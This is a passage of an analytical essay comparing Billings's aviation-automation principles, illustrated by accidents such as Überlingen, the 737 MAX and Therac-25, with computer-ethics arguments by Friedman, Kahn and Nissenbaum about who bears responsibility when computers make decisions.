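At 1.3 times the stalling speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 G, so permission to exceed 2.5 G is useless to a pilot on a slow approach. The load limit matters only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed. A hard limit on angle of attack takes away almost nothing useful as long as the sensors are right, because pulling past the stall only loses lift. But a hard limit on load keeps a pilot who is flying fast from using the structure's 50 percent safety margin, so Billings's case is much stronger against the load limit than against the angle-of-attack limit.

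Chesley Sullenberger's 2009 landing of an A320 on the Hudson River, which everyone on board survived, gave some support to both sides. He had lost power in both engines and was flying slowly. US investigators noted that the protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but also that the software had weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft touched the water. They recommended that pilots learn about this effect.

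Accident statistics do not show whether hard limits, which pilots cannot override, are safer than soft ones, which they can. Airbus reports that accidents caused by loss of control have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But its examples of such airliners include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure is better evidence for having limits than for making them hard. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways that may explain part of the decline. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new aircraft designs, calls for protection against stalls and steep banks with either kind of limit. Billings thought the emergencies that would show which kind is safer were too rare to provide much evidence.

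He also warned that protective systems can fail. In 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising near Western Australia when false angle-of-attack data caused its computers to push the nose down twice, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. More than 100 people were injured. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. A soft limit would at least have let him counter the error from the start.

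A protection can also disappear after the pilot has come to expect it. When the computers of Air France flight 447 lost reliable airspeed data over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. One of the pilots kept pulling back on his sidestick, which would normally have been much less dangerous because of the protection. The A330 stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus (2023) acknowledges that pilots in this degraded state must keep the limits in mind themselves, and says that since 2020 it has made more alerts and protections available in that state. The accident bears out Billings's concern that protective systems might change how pilots see responsibilities they still have.

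### Überlingen, 2002

Rules can also limit a pilot's discretion. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two screens, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend.

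Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. These computers exchange signals so that they send the aircraft in opposite directions. The 757's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew briefly discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

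The collision-avoidance system could only advise the Tupolev's crew, and their captain had full authority to choose between its advice and the controller's instructions. He had reason to hesitate, since the German investigators found that the international rules and manuals on the subject were incomplete and partly contradictory. The choice was dangerous because the 757's crew were relying on the Tupolev to fly the other half of a coordinated maneuver. The controller did not know that the system had issued any advisories, which violated Billings's requirement that each part of the system know what the others intend.

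The International Civil Aviation Organization afterwards clarified that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This takes away most of a captain's discretion for perhaps half a minute, but it also makes her safer because she can count on the other captain to obey too.

Airbus later automated part of the response to collision-avoidance orders. The company explained in InterPilot (2016), the magazine of the international pilots' federation, that crews were still responding incorrectly to too many of them. The automation is meant to ensure that the aircraft first moves in the right direction. In 1991, Billings expected manufacturers to give collision-avoidance, ground-proximity and windshear systems the means to act independently, and asked whether the industry should allow it. The Überlingen collision is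 a reason to allow it where two crews have to act together within seconds.

### Germanwings 9525, 2015

Letting pilots overrule automation protects passengers only if the person at the controls wants to protect them. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit of his A320 while it was cruising at 38,000 feet over France. The co-pilot, who had concealed a mental illness from the airline, locked him out and set the autopilot's altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

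The captain was still legally the pilot in command, but he had no control of the flight. The co-pilot was controlling it in a way he had no right to. Manufacturers had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks, and a person inside could block the emergency code that let people outside open them. This design assumed that any attacker would be outside.

Envelope protection made no difference, because the aircraft stayed within its limits all the way down. The ground proximity warning sounded but could not take control. Billings had been willing to consider automation that would refuse to fly into the ground even on a pilot's explicit instructions, and most people would want it in this case. But a suicidal pilot would switch such a system off if the design allowed it. If the design did not, an error in the system's map or position data might stop an innocent crew from landing.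 A designer would have to show that such errors would kill fewer people than deliberate crashes, which are very rare.

European regulators instead recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, and later let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves. A second person can intervene without any new software, although a flight attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot.

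### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Fighter pilots face a more common version of the same danger, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make them black out. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 G and returns control to the pilot.

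In 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona in a turn of more than 8 G. His F-16 was diving toward the desert at supersonic speed when its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. Under management by consent, the system would have needed his approval to act, which he could not give while unconscious. Air Force and manufacturer accounts credit the system with saving at least ten pilots.

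A conscious pilot can override the system by holding down a switch. Its developers also ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because they expected pilots to turn off a system that interfered with low flying. Intervening late helps the system stay out of the way, but this would be harder in an airliner, which cannot pull up as sharply. The software would have to act earlier, when the crew might still be flying a normal approach among mountains.

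### The 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX could switch off the system that contributed to two crashes, and the aircraft did not have Airbus's hard limits. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. At high angles of attack they tended to lift the nose, so the control column did not become heavier to pull in the way certification rules require. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

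MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. *Boeing’s new cockpit design*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, lists this reliance on one sensor among the choices that contributed to the crashes.

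On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down soon after takeoff, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

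Before the first crash, Boeing had told airline pilots essentially nothing about MCAS and, with the FAA's agreement, had left its description out of the flight crew manual. Boeing reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots already had a procedure for, and assumed they would respond within about four seconds. But a runaway stabilizer usually keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The false reading also set off warnings about airspeed and an approaching stall, which competed for the crew's attention.

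Pilots had three ways to resist MCAS:

- **Pull the column.** This moved the elevators, but if the stabilizer had moved far enough they could not overcome it, as at Nagoya. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing had removed that safeguard for MCAS.
- **Use the trim switches.** These stopped MCAS and could reverse its effect, but only until it started again.
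- **Cut off the power.** Two switches beside the thrust levers disconnected the stabilizer's motor, and the pilots could then turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, used the cutoff switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who by then had Boeing's instructions, used the switches too. But the aircraft was flying very fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not turn the trim wheel. They appear to have restored electric power to use the trim motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

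MCAS most clearly broke Billings's requirement that the operator be informed. Pilots who did not know of the system could not predict or monitor its actions, so it broke those two requirements as well. It also broke his guideline that control automation should never make a difficult situation worse. MCAS was formally subordinate to the pilots, and even compatible with Boeing's philosophy of final pilot authority, because they could disable it. But to do so in time, they had to identify an unfamiliar fault within seconds, and if they acted too late, they might not have enough strength to move the stabilizer.

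The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The system now compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training that covers MCAS. Pilots can now overrule MCAS by pulling back, as they naturally would when the nose drops, even before they know why it dropped.

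JDA Solutions, a consultancy, reports that Boeing's engineers now speak of "explainable automation," in which pilots can understand every automated action and easily override it when necessary. This is close to what Billings meant by accountable and subordinate automation, but a consultancy's description of a design philosophy is weak evidence of how future aircraft will work.

### Limits accepted in advance

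Pilots can remain in command without being able to veto the automation at every moment. Billings made an exception for predefined situations and accepted that pilots could rely on rules they had agreed to beforehand. A hard limit on angle of attack can be such a rule, as can the rule adopted after Überlingen. The captain knows when the limit applies and what will happen, so she can plan around it, and she remains free to decide where the aircraft goes. MCAS did not qualify before the crashes because pilots did not know about it and so could not have agreed to it.

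Billings would not have gone quite this far, since he wanted an easy override even then. His argument about recovery is strong where the automation might act on false data, as it did on the Qantas flight, but much weaker where an override would mostly let pilots stall. A designer can reasonably make a stall limit hard if several independent sensors must agree before it acts and the pilot can shut it off when they disagree.

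Fairness is harder to satisfy, because a pilot can "accept" the limits in only a weak sense. Airlines choose the aircraft, and a pilot who dislikes its limits can usually only learn them or find another job. Rogers flew the A320 while arguing publicly that its limits were wrong. He learned the limits in training but had not chosen them. It would be fair to hold a captain in that position responsible for how she flies within the limits, but not for an injury caused by a limit that operates wrongly and that she cannot stop.

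## The computer-ethics argument for keeping people responsible

Friedman and Kahn (1992), in *Human agency and responsible computing*, argued that no computer of the time could be morally responsible. By their argument, if an aircraft's software injured passengers and the captain had no way to stop it, the computer still would not be responsible. Friedman and Kahn were asking what kinds of thing can have moral responsibility at all, whereas Billings had taken the pilot's responsibility from aviation law.

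They reasoned that moral responsibility requires a capacity for intentions, which computers as then conceived lack, so computers cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They argued that designers should avoid designs that lead people to act as if a computer were responsible, or as if its users were not.

### Why responsibility requires intentions

Suppose a falling boulder kills a hiker. In one case, the ground under the boulder shifted. In another, someone who wanted the hiker dead pushed it, knowing what it would do. Someone is morally responsible only in the second case. Friedman and Kahn concluded that a thing must be capable of intentionality to be responsible. By intentionality, they meant having beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and will.

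The premise requires only that a person have the capacity, not that they intend the harm, although the boulder example could suggest that people are responsible only for harm they intend. A nurse who carelessly gives the wrong dose intends no harm, but she has the capacity because she understands what a dose does and could have checked it.

The claim that computers lack this capacity was more controversial. The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot or too cold. Friedman and Kahn considered two interpretations of this argument. It could mean that human beliefs are like a thermostat's, and that the experience of deciding something has no effect on what a person does. They admitted that nobody can conclusively disprove this, but they saw no evidence for it and pointed out that it would remove the difference between accidental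 and intended harm.

Or it could mean that machines have real mental states. Here they relied on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People hand in Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

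This is the least secure part of the argument. Many critics have replied that the whole system of man, rule book and symbols might have the understanding that the man lacks. Friedman and Kahn acknowledged the dispute and thought Searle had defended himself well. They also limited their claim to computers "as we can conceive of them today," and allowed that something other than a brain might one day have a mind. But Searle's argument covers anything that works only by running a program, however fast or capable the program is. If the argument is sound, it applies to a current language model as much as to the medical software of 1992.

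Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people, unlike computers, can be morally responsible for what happens through computers. It does not establish who is responsible in a particular case, or that anyone is.

### Delegated decisions in intensive care

Friedman and Kahn worried that a computer system can weaken its users' sense of their own moral agency by giving them mechanical tasks whose purpose they hardly understand. They also worried that a system can appear to be an agent itself, so that people blame it for the results, and they therefore advised against interfaces that imitate human conversation. Delegating decisions to a computer can cause both problems at once.

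One of Friedman and Kahn's examples was closed-loop drug delivery, in which a computer monitors a patient in intensive care and adjusts the drugs without anyone approving each change. Doctors had tried such a system to control blood pressure after open-heart surgery. Supporters said these systems were safer and more effective than adjusting drugs by hand, and saved nurses work. But a computer may check fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside, or lack instructions for an unusual patient, and so give the wrong drug. Under Friedman and Kahn's argument, the computer cannot bear any of the moral responsibility for that error.

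Their main example was APACHE, a computer model that predicts an intensive-care patient's chance of survival. They discussed using it to decide when to withdraw life support, which hospitals were not yet doing. If APACHE predicted that a patient would die and then switched off the ventilator, the machine would appear to the family to have made a decision, and the doctors and nurses could distance themselves from ending the patient's life.

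Some of APACHE's developers wanted doctors to use it only for consultation. Friedman and Kahn agreed that this was better, but doubted it would be enough. If the model's predictions kept turning out to be right, doctors would come to trust them, and the predictions would gain authority in the profession. Eventually even an experienced doctor might find it hard to disagree with them.

If a patient dies, a doctor who overruled a usually accurate model will have to explain herself, but one who followed it probably won't. Doctors' approval may then become perfunctory, as Billings feared a pilot's consent might, so that the computer in effect makes the decision.

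Friedman and Kahn imagined this sequence and had no hospital data showing that it happened. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings later raised the same concern about military systems, warning that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of moral agency.

They proposed involving future users in the design. They cited a project in which hospital nurses helped decide what problems a computerized record system should solve and how. People who have shaped a system are more likely to feel responsible for how they use it. But this does little for a nurse who joins the hospital five years later.

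### Whom computer science students blamed

The argument assumes that people treat computers as responsible. Someone who says "it's the computer's fault" may mean it literally or only as a figure of speech. Friedman and Millett investigated this in *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995) by interviewing 29 male computer science undergraduates at a research university in California for an hour and a half each.

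At first, 79 percent of the students said that computers could make decisions, 45 percent said that they could have intentions, and 83 percent attributed at least one of these to them. The students' explanations make these figures weaker support for the worry than they first appear. Everyone who said that computers make decisions also said that computers decide differently from people, and nearly all the students, whichever answer they gave, mentioned that computers follow fixed rules. They agreed about how computers work but disagreed about whether to call it deciding. The students who attributed intentions to computers could give only vague reasons.

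The interviewers then described two computer errors. In one, a medical system gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a system for rating job seekers rejected a qualified worker. Each story had three versions: the system ran by itself, someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or an expert with authority (such as the attending physician) oversaw its use.

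On average, 21 percent of the students, or about six of the 29, consistently blamed the computer. The proportion did not differ significantly between the two stories or among the three versions. But so few students blamed the computer that the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Students also blamed computers and people for different reasons. Of their reasons for blaming a computer, 96 percent referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, while 80 percent of their reasons for blaming a person referred to a failure to meet some reasonable standard, such as negligence. They almost always excused computers by saying that a computer isn't the sort of thing one can blame, but excused people mostly because the person had performed adequately or had deferred to an authority.

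Some of the six may therefore have blamed the computer only as a cause, as one might blame ice for a car crash. Friedman and Millett drew the stronger conclusion that some computer-literate people hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. They recommended that systems make clear to users that a person is responsible for the consequences.

The sample cannot show how common it is to blame computers. All the students were men studying the same subject at one university (Friedman and Millett had tried to recruit as many women, but few were enrolled). Even if the sample had been random, the true proportion among such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 38 percent. People who know less about computers might blame them more often, but the study did not include any. The students also judged imaginary errors, and the interviewers did not compare different interfaces.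 The study therefore supports the claim that some people blame computers, but it doesn't test whether a better design would stop them.

### The Therac-25 and four barriers to accountability

Knowing that only people can be responsible is of limited use if nobody can work out which people are. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed this problem in *Computing and Accountability* (1994). Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007) reprinted it with Friedman and Kahn's paper. By accountability she meant that someone answers for a harm or risk, which is different from Billings's accountable automation. In her account, a person is to blame if her action or omission was a significant cause of the harm and she was at fault, either because she intended it or failed to take reasonable precautions.

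Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. By her count, three of them died from their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the overdoses to several causes, including at least two significant programming errors.

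One of these errors appeared when an operator selected X-ray treatment by mistake and changed it to electron treatment within about eight seconds. The screen showed the new setting, but part of the machine was still set up for X-rays, which needed a much stronger beam. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that would have blocked the beam, but AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. It also reused code from the earlier models, assuming the code was safe because nobody had been hurt, but the interlocks had been hiding its errors.

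Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it hard to hold anyone accountable in such cases.

**Many hands.** No single person was both the direct cause of the overdoses and clearly at fault. The technicians who pressed the buttons were the most direct human cause, but they had little reason to suspect the settings on their screens. The engineers who left out the interlocks and tested the software poorly were more at fault, but far from the patients. AECL's managers were slow to respond to complaints, and at one hospital the monitor for watching the patient was broken.

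Nissenbaum answered that several people can each be fully accountable. Blame differs from compensation, which people can divide. If three parties owe a patient $3 million, each can pay $1 million, and if one pays it all, the patient has no further claim on the others. But an engineer who skipped a test is no less to blame because a manager also ignored a warning.

Programmers expect any large program to contain bugs, so a failure caused by one can look like bad luck. Nissenbaum contrasted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose designers followed the best knowledge of their day, with the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched despite known problems with its seals. She wanted people to ask which of these a software failure resembles. The first Therac-25 overdose is hard to classify, but the later ones look more like Challenger, because by then AECL had heard of injuries and did not warn other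 clinics properly.

**Blaming the computer.** A computer is often the most direct cause of a harm and may be doing a job that a responsible person used to do, so it is easy to blame the computer and look no further. Saying that the Therac-25's software failed is true, but it leaves out the people who decided to rely on software alone. At first, though, people trusted the machine too much. One technician reportedly told a patient who was crying out in pain that the machine could not have burned him. Leveson and Turner report that staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, kept treating a woman with the same machine after she developed a striped reddening on her hip.

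**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claimed strong rights over their programs but used license agreements to disclaim responsibility for damage the programs caused. The Therac-25 is a weaker example of this barrier. One patient sued the hospital, the manufacturer and the service company in 1985, but they settled, so no court decided how to divide the liability. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for defective consumer software and other software with a large effect on people's lives. The producer would have to pay for harm even if no one proved it was at fault, as milk producers do when spoiled milk makes people ill.

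Nissenbaum defended accountability on practical grounds, arguing that people who must answer for a harm have the strongest motive to prevent it. The Therac-25 case gives this only mixed support. Leveson and Turner note that fear of liability and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes, and they declined to criticize the manufacturer or anyone else. Nissenbaum thought their findings were an excellent basis for such criticism. Both positions are reasonable. Aviation partly avoids the conflict between liability and disclosure by letting pilots report incidents in confidence, but there was no comparable source of information for the Therac-25. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the overdoses, so information about how AECL developed the software remains incomplete. Any verdict on individual engineers would therefore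 be uncertain.

Nissenbaum, with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), later applied the four barriers to machine learning. Programmers do not write most of the rules that machine-learning systems follow, which makes it even harder to say whose mistake an error was.

### What designers owe their clients

Nobody can call a programmer negligent without some standard of what a careful programmer does. The need for such a standard is the central concern of Johnson and Mulvey (1995) in *Accountability and computer decision systems*. They analyzed a short hypothetical scenario by asking what norms applied and what responsibilities each person's role carried. They concluded that system designers should spell out standards of behavior for themselves as part of becoming a profession.

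The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a proposal that designers and clients have a fiduciary relationship, in which one party seeks the other's expertise to make better decisions, as a patient does with a doctor. The two share the decisions and rely on continuing trust. Without such norms, designers can say that they do not control how clients use a system, while users expect the designers to answer for any disaster.

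If a hospital buys a closed-loop drug system, agreed norms might require the designer to tell the hospital that she has not tested it on children, and might require the hospital to make sure that doctors know this. If the system then harms a child, investigators can ask which of them failed in their duty. This makes the problem of many hands easier, because each person's fault depends on her role and not on how close she was to the injury.

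The fiduciary model works best when a designer builds a system for a particular client, and less well when a company sells software to thousands of strangers. It also leaves out the patient, who has the most to lose but is neither the designer nor the client.

### Whether a machine could be responsible

Friedman and Kahn's first premise, that moral responsibility requires intentions, has had many critics. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders challenged part of it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They proposed that something is an agent if it can interact with its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting, and change the rules by which it does so. They called such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no mind. A drug system that learned from each patient's reactions might qualify.

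Floridi and Sanders contradict Friedman and Kahn less than they seem to. They used "moral agent" to mean a source of good or harm, not a being that people can properly hold responsible. They said that an artificial agent could be accountable, meaning that people could trace a harm to it and then modify, disconnect or delete it. People can do this without blaming the agent, and Floridi and Sanders did not claim that it was morally responsible.

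Snapper (2009), in *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*, went further by modeling a medical computer as an agent that people can deem responsible for certain kinds of error. This might help a hospital distinguish the computer's mistakes from the doctor's. But treating a computer as responsible doesn't show that it deserves blame, and an injured patient would still need someone to compensate her.

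Christian List gave a stronger argument for machine responsibility in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People already hold companies responsible for what they do, although a company has no consciousness of its own. They do so because a company can face a moral choice, form a judgment about it and control what it does. List argued, tentatively, that an artificial system that met such conditions could be responsible too. He thinks intentions do not require consciousness, so the premise about intentions could be true without excluding machines.

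One difficulty with the comparison is that a company consists of people. Its directors can feel ashamed of what it did, and a fine costs its shareholders money, but a machine might have nobody to respond to blame. List partly anticipated this and suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers build them to act as moral agents or someone else accepts liability for them.

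Carissa Véliz argued the opposite in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She held that an algorithm cannot be responsible because it feels nothing. Someone who has never experienced pain cannot fully understand what it means to inflict it, and a system that feels nothing cannot value anything. It might rank avoiding pain above saving money, but only as items on a list. Her argument does not depend on Searle's Chinese room, so it could support Friedman and Kahn's conclusion even if Searle's argument fails.

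But Véliz's argument may be too strict. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still be responsible for hurting others. She could reply that they experience other kinds of suffering, which seems right, but then the dispute is about how much feeling moral understanding requires. Nobody has settled that question, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything.

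The disagreement between List and Véliz does not matter for the systems that Friedman and Kahn discussed. A blood-pressure controller does not form moral judgments, so it fails both List's conditions and Véliz's. Friedman and Kahn's conclusion is reasonable for such machines. It is less secure for future systems that can weigh moral reasons and act on them, because whether such systems could be responsible depends on whether List or Véliz is right.

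### The design advice without the premise

If some machines can be responsible, Friedman and Kahn's advice not to make computers look like agents would lose its main justification for those machines, because the appearance would be accurate. The advice would still apply to the many systems that only seem to have intentions. Friedman and Millett's advice would also need revising, because telling users that only a person is responsible might be false.

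The advice not to reduce users to mechanical roles is much easier to defend. The philosopher John Ladd pointed out in 1989 that one person's responsibility does not exclude anyone else's. The same would be true if one of the parties were a machine. A doctor who approves a computer's recommendation to withdraw life support is responsible for her approval, whether or not the computer is also responsible for the recommendation, so she needs to understand what she is approving.

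Nissenbaum had already written that deciding who is accountable should not have to wait until philosophers settle whether computers really think or intend. When a computer takes over a task from a responsible person, people should decide which humans will answer for it. This would matter even more if machines could be responsible, because a company could then blame its product and have a credible philosophical argument for doing so.

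Friedman's later work on value-sensitive design also includes a requirement, accountability, that does not depend on a theory of mind. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) defines accountability as the properties of a system that let people trace an action to a particular person, group or institution. A record of who set a drug system's limits and who changed its software would help make the system accountable in this sense. But people can also trace a dose to a doctor who approved it without understanding it, so tracing actions is not enough unless designers also follow the earlier advice about users' roles.

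This argument does not rule out closed-loop systems. A computer may control blood pressure better than a nurse who adjusts the drug every few minutes, and asking the nurse to approve each change could turn her into the mechanical user that Friedman and Kahn wanted to avoid. Instead, the doctor could choose the target pressure, set a maximum dose and decide when an alarm should alert staff to come to the bedside. The doctor would then be responsible for those choices, and the designers would be responsible for making sure the software followed them.

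## Where the two arguments agree and differ

Billings would probably have accepted a closed-loop drug system that works within limits set by a doctor, because the doctor stays in command of the treatment. Friedman and Kahn would probably have accepted it too, because the doctor makes the important decisions and has no reason to think the computer made them for her. The two arguments often support the same design, but they start from different claims about responsibility, and some designs satisfy only one of the arguments.

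| | Billings | Friedman and Kahn |
|---|---|---|
| Why people are responsible | Law and office make them so | Only people have the capacity for moral responsibility |
| Support for that claim | Assumed | Argued for |
| What responsibility requires | Authority, with enough involvement and information for control | Intentions and understanding |
| Who is responsible | The operator | Users and designers (Nissenbaum adds managers and firms) |
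| What counts as success | Fewer accidents, and operators with authority to match their responsibility | People who recognize their own responsibility and don't shift it to a machine |

### Office and moral agency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many discussions of computing rely on four senses of "responsibility" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished. Hart illustrated them with a ship's captain. The captain has role-responsibility for the passengers' safety because of his job. If he gets drunk and wrecks the ship, he has causal responsibility for the loss. He has liability-responsibility if a court can punish him or make him pay. He has capacity-responsibility if he is sane enough to understand and control what he does.

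Billings's premise concerns the role-responsibility that federal regulations give the pilot in command, whereas Friedman and Kahn's concerns capacity-responsibility, which no regulation can grant or remove.

Either premise could therefore fail without the other. If the FAA made the airline responsible for each flight instead of the captain, Billings's premise would no longer hold, but Friedman and Kahn's argument would be unaffected. If somebody built a machine with real intentions, Friedman and Kahn's conclusion would no longer apply to every computer, but the captain would remain legally responsible until the regulation changed.

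Billings assumes human responsibility without arguing for it. Friedman and Kahn's argument would fill part of that gap, because it explains why a captain cannot pass her moral responsibility to the autopilot. It doesn't explain why the captain should be responsible rather than the airline or the programmer.

### Having control and feeling responsible

Philosophers commonly hold that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Billings's requirements for effective command are close to these two conditions, although he derived them from what a pilot needs to fly safely. Friedman and Kahn likewise wanted users to understand the purpose of their work. Both arguments are therefore reasons not to make someone approve actions she cannot judge.

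Billings was concerned with what operators can do, while Friedman and Kahn were also concerned with how users see themselves. People can feel in control of a system without being in control of it. Before the Lion Air crash, the pilots of the 737 MAX had every reason to feel in command of the aircraft, because they did not know about MCAS. Examining the pilots' sense of responsibility, which concerned Friedman and Kahn, would not have revealed the problem, but checking whether they were informed, as Billings required, would have.

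A doctor using APACHE could have the opposite problem. She may have authority, information and time to think, and still regard the model as the one that decides. Billings might say she isn't really involved. Friedman and Kahn have a better explanation, that she no longer sees the decision as hers.

Friedman and Millett found some evidence that people, like Billings, connect blame with authority. When their students explained why they did not blame a person for a computer error, 41 percent of the reasons they gave were that the person had deferred to an authority, perhaps out of habit, for lack of autonomy, or because the authority had more power or knowledge. These students seem to have accepted something like Billings's fairness argument without having heard it. The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the percentage counts reasons, not people. It also measures only the students'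 opinions about what is fair, which could be wrong.

### Who has to answer, and for what

Billings wrote for designers, but he focused on the operator's responsibility. Computer ethicists also considered the responsibility of people who did not operate the system. After the crash near Strasbourg, a reader of Billings would ask what the captain needed to notice his rate of descent. A reader of Nissenbaum would also ask about the engineers who let one button change the meaning of a number, the airline that chose not to install a ground proximity warning system, and the authorities that did not require one.

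Neither the captain nor the engineers represent the passengers. Friedman and colleagues call people who are affected by a system without using it "indirect stakeholders," and criticize designers for often ignoring them. Their example is medical records systems, whose designers gave too little attention to patients' privacy. Billings cared about passengers' safety, but he treats them as people the pilot protects and gives them no say in how much authority the pilot should have.

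The two arguments also need different evidence. Accident rates and simulator studies can show whether Billings's requirements make flying safer, but not whether the people held responsible for accidents deserve to be.

Suppose a new autopilot halves the number of fatal accidents, but is so complicated that nobody can work out who was at fault in those that remain. Billings's recovery argument gives no reason to reject it. Nissenbaum would consider the loss of accountability a serious drawback. Billings would too, on grounds of fairness, if the captain still had to answer for accidents she could not have prevented. The two arguments come closest on fairness, because both hold that it is wrong to make someone responsible merely because she was nearest to the machine.

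Computer ethicists also cared about safety. Friedman and colleagues put human welfare first in a list of twelve values that designers should consider, and the list also includes accountability. They would have to weigh the lives saved against the accountability lost.

### What contact there was

Friedman knew that aircraft raised the question. She and Millett opened their 1995 paper with a list of computers that take part in decisions affecting people's lives: medical expert systems, "automated pilots," loan approval software and computer-guided missiles. But neither of the errors they asked students about involved aircraft, and both of the paper's references are about people's social responses to computers. Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote about airlines in 1996, but their subject was reservation systems that favored some carriers' flights.

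Friedman, Kahn and Nissenbaum are not known to have cited Billings, Earl Wiener or David Woods on this subject, or to have been cited by them. The 2019 book *Value Sensitive Design*, by Friedman and colleagues, traces the approach back to the 1992 paper but does not cite Billings, and the only Wiener in its index is Norbert, the founder of cybernetics. Billings could have cited Friedman and Kahn's paper only in his later work, because his 1991 memorandum appeared before it. A citation may have been overlooked, since Woods in particular published a great deal, but a passing reference would not show that one argument shaped the other.

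The best-documented link between the two arguments is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studied how people use software. Friedman and colleagues name him among the early supporters of their work, and he had expressed both concerns before either argument appeared in the form discussed here. In a conference keynote, *Human Values and the Future of Technology*, Shneiderman (1990) complained that confusing systems let users and designers "blame the machine," and predicted that better designs would lead both groups to accept responsibility. He also said that air traffic controllers wanted a machine that reduced their errors and helped them in emergencies, not one that did their job. He believed that more personal responsibility would improve service, but offered no evidence.

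In February 1997 Shneiderman and Billings were in the same 17-person discussion group at the National Science Foundation workshop where Billings gave his plenary talk. *Serving Human Needs Through Human Centered Systems*, by Lesk, Wiederhold and colleagues, reported the group's conclusions. The group wanted users to feel that they had solved a problem themselves instead of turning it over to "a black box." It also wanted a user who "not only feels in control, but actually is in control" of the information, which is consistent with Billings's own argument.

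However, Lesk and colleagues credit Shneiderman with a major contribution to the report and list Billings only as an attendee. They cite neither Billings nor Friedman. Their four criteria for a human-centered system are that designers analyze the users' tasks, measure the benefits to people, take account of human skills and make the system easy to adapt. None of these criteria concerns who is responsible for the result. Most of their examples are about finding information, such as showing a patient's earlier test results on an emergency-room screen within fifteen seconds.

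The meeting also came too late to explain the resemblance, because both arguments had been in print for about five years by then. The arguments developed in parallel. Computers were taking over work that responsible people had done, and researchers in both fields could see the difficulty without reading each other's work.

Later researchers brought the fields together. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studied how people supervise automation, shared Friedman and Kahn's concern about moral agency. She applied value-sensitive design to engineering in a 2006 paper that Friedman and colleagues cite. By then, Billings had already been arguing for human command for fifteen years.

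### User autonomy and command

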